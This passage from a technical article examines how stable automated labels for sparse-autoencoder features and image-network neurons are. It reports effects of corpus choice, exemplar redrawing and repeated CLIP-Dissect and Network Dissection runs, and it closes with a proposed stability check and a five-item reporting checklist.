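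Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 200 contexts instead of 20, so their individual scores are probably more stable. By the same kind of calculation as before, a detection score of 0.74 would have a chance error of about 0.03. The middle half of their detection scores with RedPajama ran from 0.63 to 0.85, so most of that spread must reflect real differences between labels or features. A new draw of exemplars could still change the labels, and their comparison of medians would not show it.

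### The corpus also decides which features get a label

An average score leaves out any feature that never fires in the corpus. When Paulo and colleagues replaced RedPajama with the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features that never fired fell from 15% to 1%, and the share that fired fewer than 200 times halved to 15%. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama, which suggests that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

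Van der Ben and colleagues used much less text, 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens from each corpus. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired at least once on the Pile sample, 215 fired on Wikipedia and only 190 on all four corpora. Their comparison across corpora therefore leaves out the features most likely to be specific to one kind of text.

Even among those 258 features, 115 had fewer than ten activating excerpts in the Pile sample. For these features, the draw experiment's pool of 100 strong excerpts must have either contained far fewer than 100 or included excerpts on which the feature did not activate.

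### Relabeling image neurons 100 times

The clearest evidence that labels themselves change comes from image networks. Yan and colleagues labeled each neuron 100 times, each time using a new set of images drawn at random from the original set. An image could be drawn more than once, so each new set contained about 63% of the original images.

The labels came from Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, which both choose from a fixed list of concepts. CLIP-Dissect uses an image-text model to find the concept that best matches the neuron's activations. The table shows how often a neuron received its most common label and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of its runs, both averaged over neurons.

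| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels for 90% | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

With CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16, a neuron received its most common label only about half the time, even though the collections overlapped heavily. Neither method was always more stable, since Network Dissection had both the best and worst results. Some of the changes may be harmless, because long concept lists contain near-synonyms. As the collection grew from 100 images to 50,000, the CLIP-Dissect label for one ResNet-50 neuron changed from "merchandising" to "slogan" and then to "signage", which are at least related.

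Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels until the set covers, for example, 95 of the 100 labeling runs. A large set means that the evidence doesn't clearly favor one label, but readers can't tell from it whether the neuron has several meanings or none of the candidates fits well. Repeating the labeling 100 times added only about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect, because the activations need to be computed just once.

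With language models, each new label requires another call to an explainer. Kim and colleagues independently generate three labels for each feature and treat agreement among the labels as a sign of reliability, but warn that explainers may agree because they share biases.

### A stability check and a checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check before interpreting differences in scores. A researcher repeats the procedure several times, changing only the draw of examples. The intraclass correlation (ICC) should be at least 0.5, and the lists of best features should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance.

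The second threshold is very lenient. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so two lists can pass while sharing, on average, fewer than one of their ten features. A researcher who wants to study particular features should require much more overlap.

A label can also be wrong even if it stays the same across draws. For the invented feature from the first section, nearly all of the 100 strongest contexts are of kind A, so an explainer that sees ten of them will probably write "A" on every draw. That label would leave out kind B. Redrawing examples can reveal this omission only if the draws cover the whole activation range.

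The researchers also propose that every study report five things:

- the corpus, with its size and the kind of text it contains
- the number of exemplars and the rule for choosing them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

This five-item list leaves out the scorer and the number of test texts, so a reader who had only the list would not know that each detection score came from 20 texts. The paper's experiments used one scorer, one layer per model and between 100 and 267 features per condition, so the exact ICC values may not apply elsewhere.
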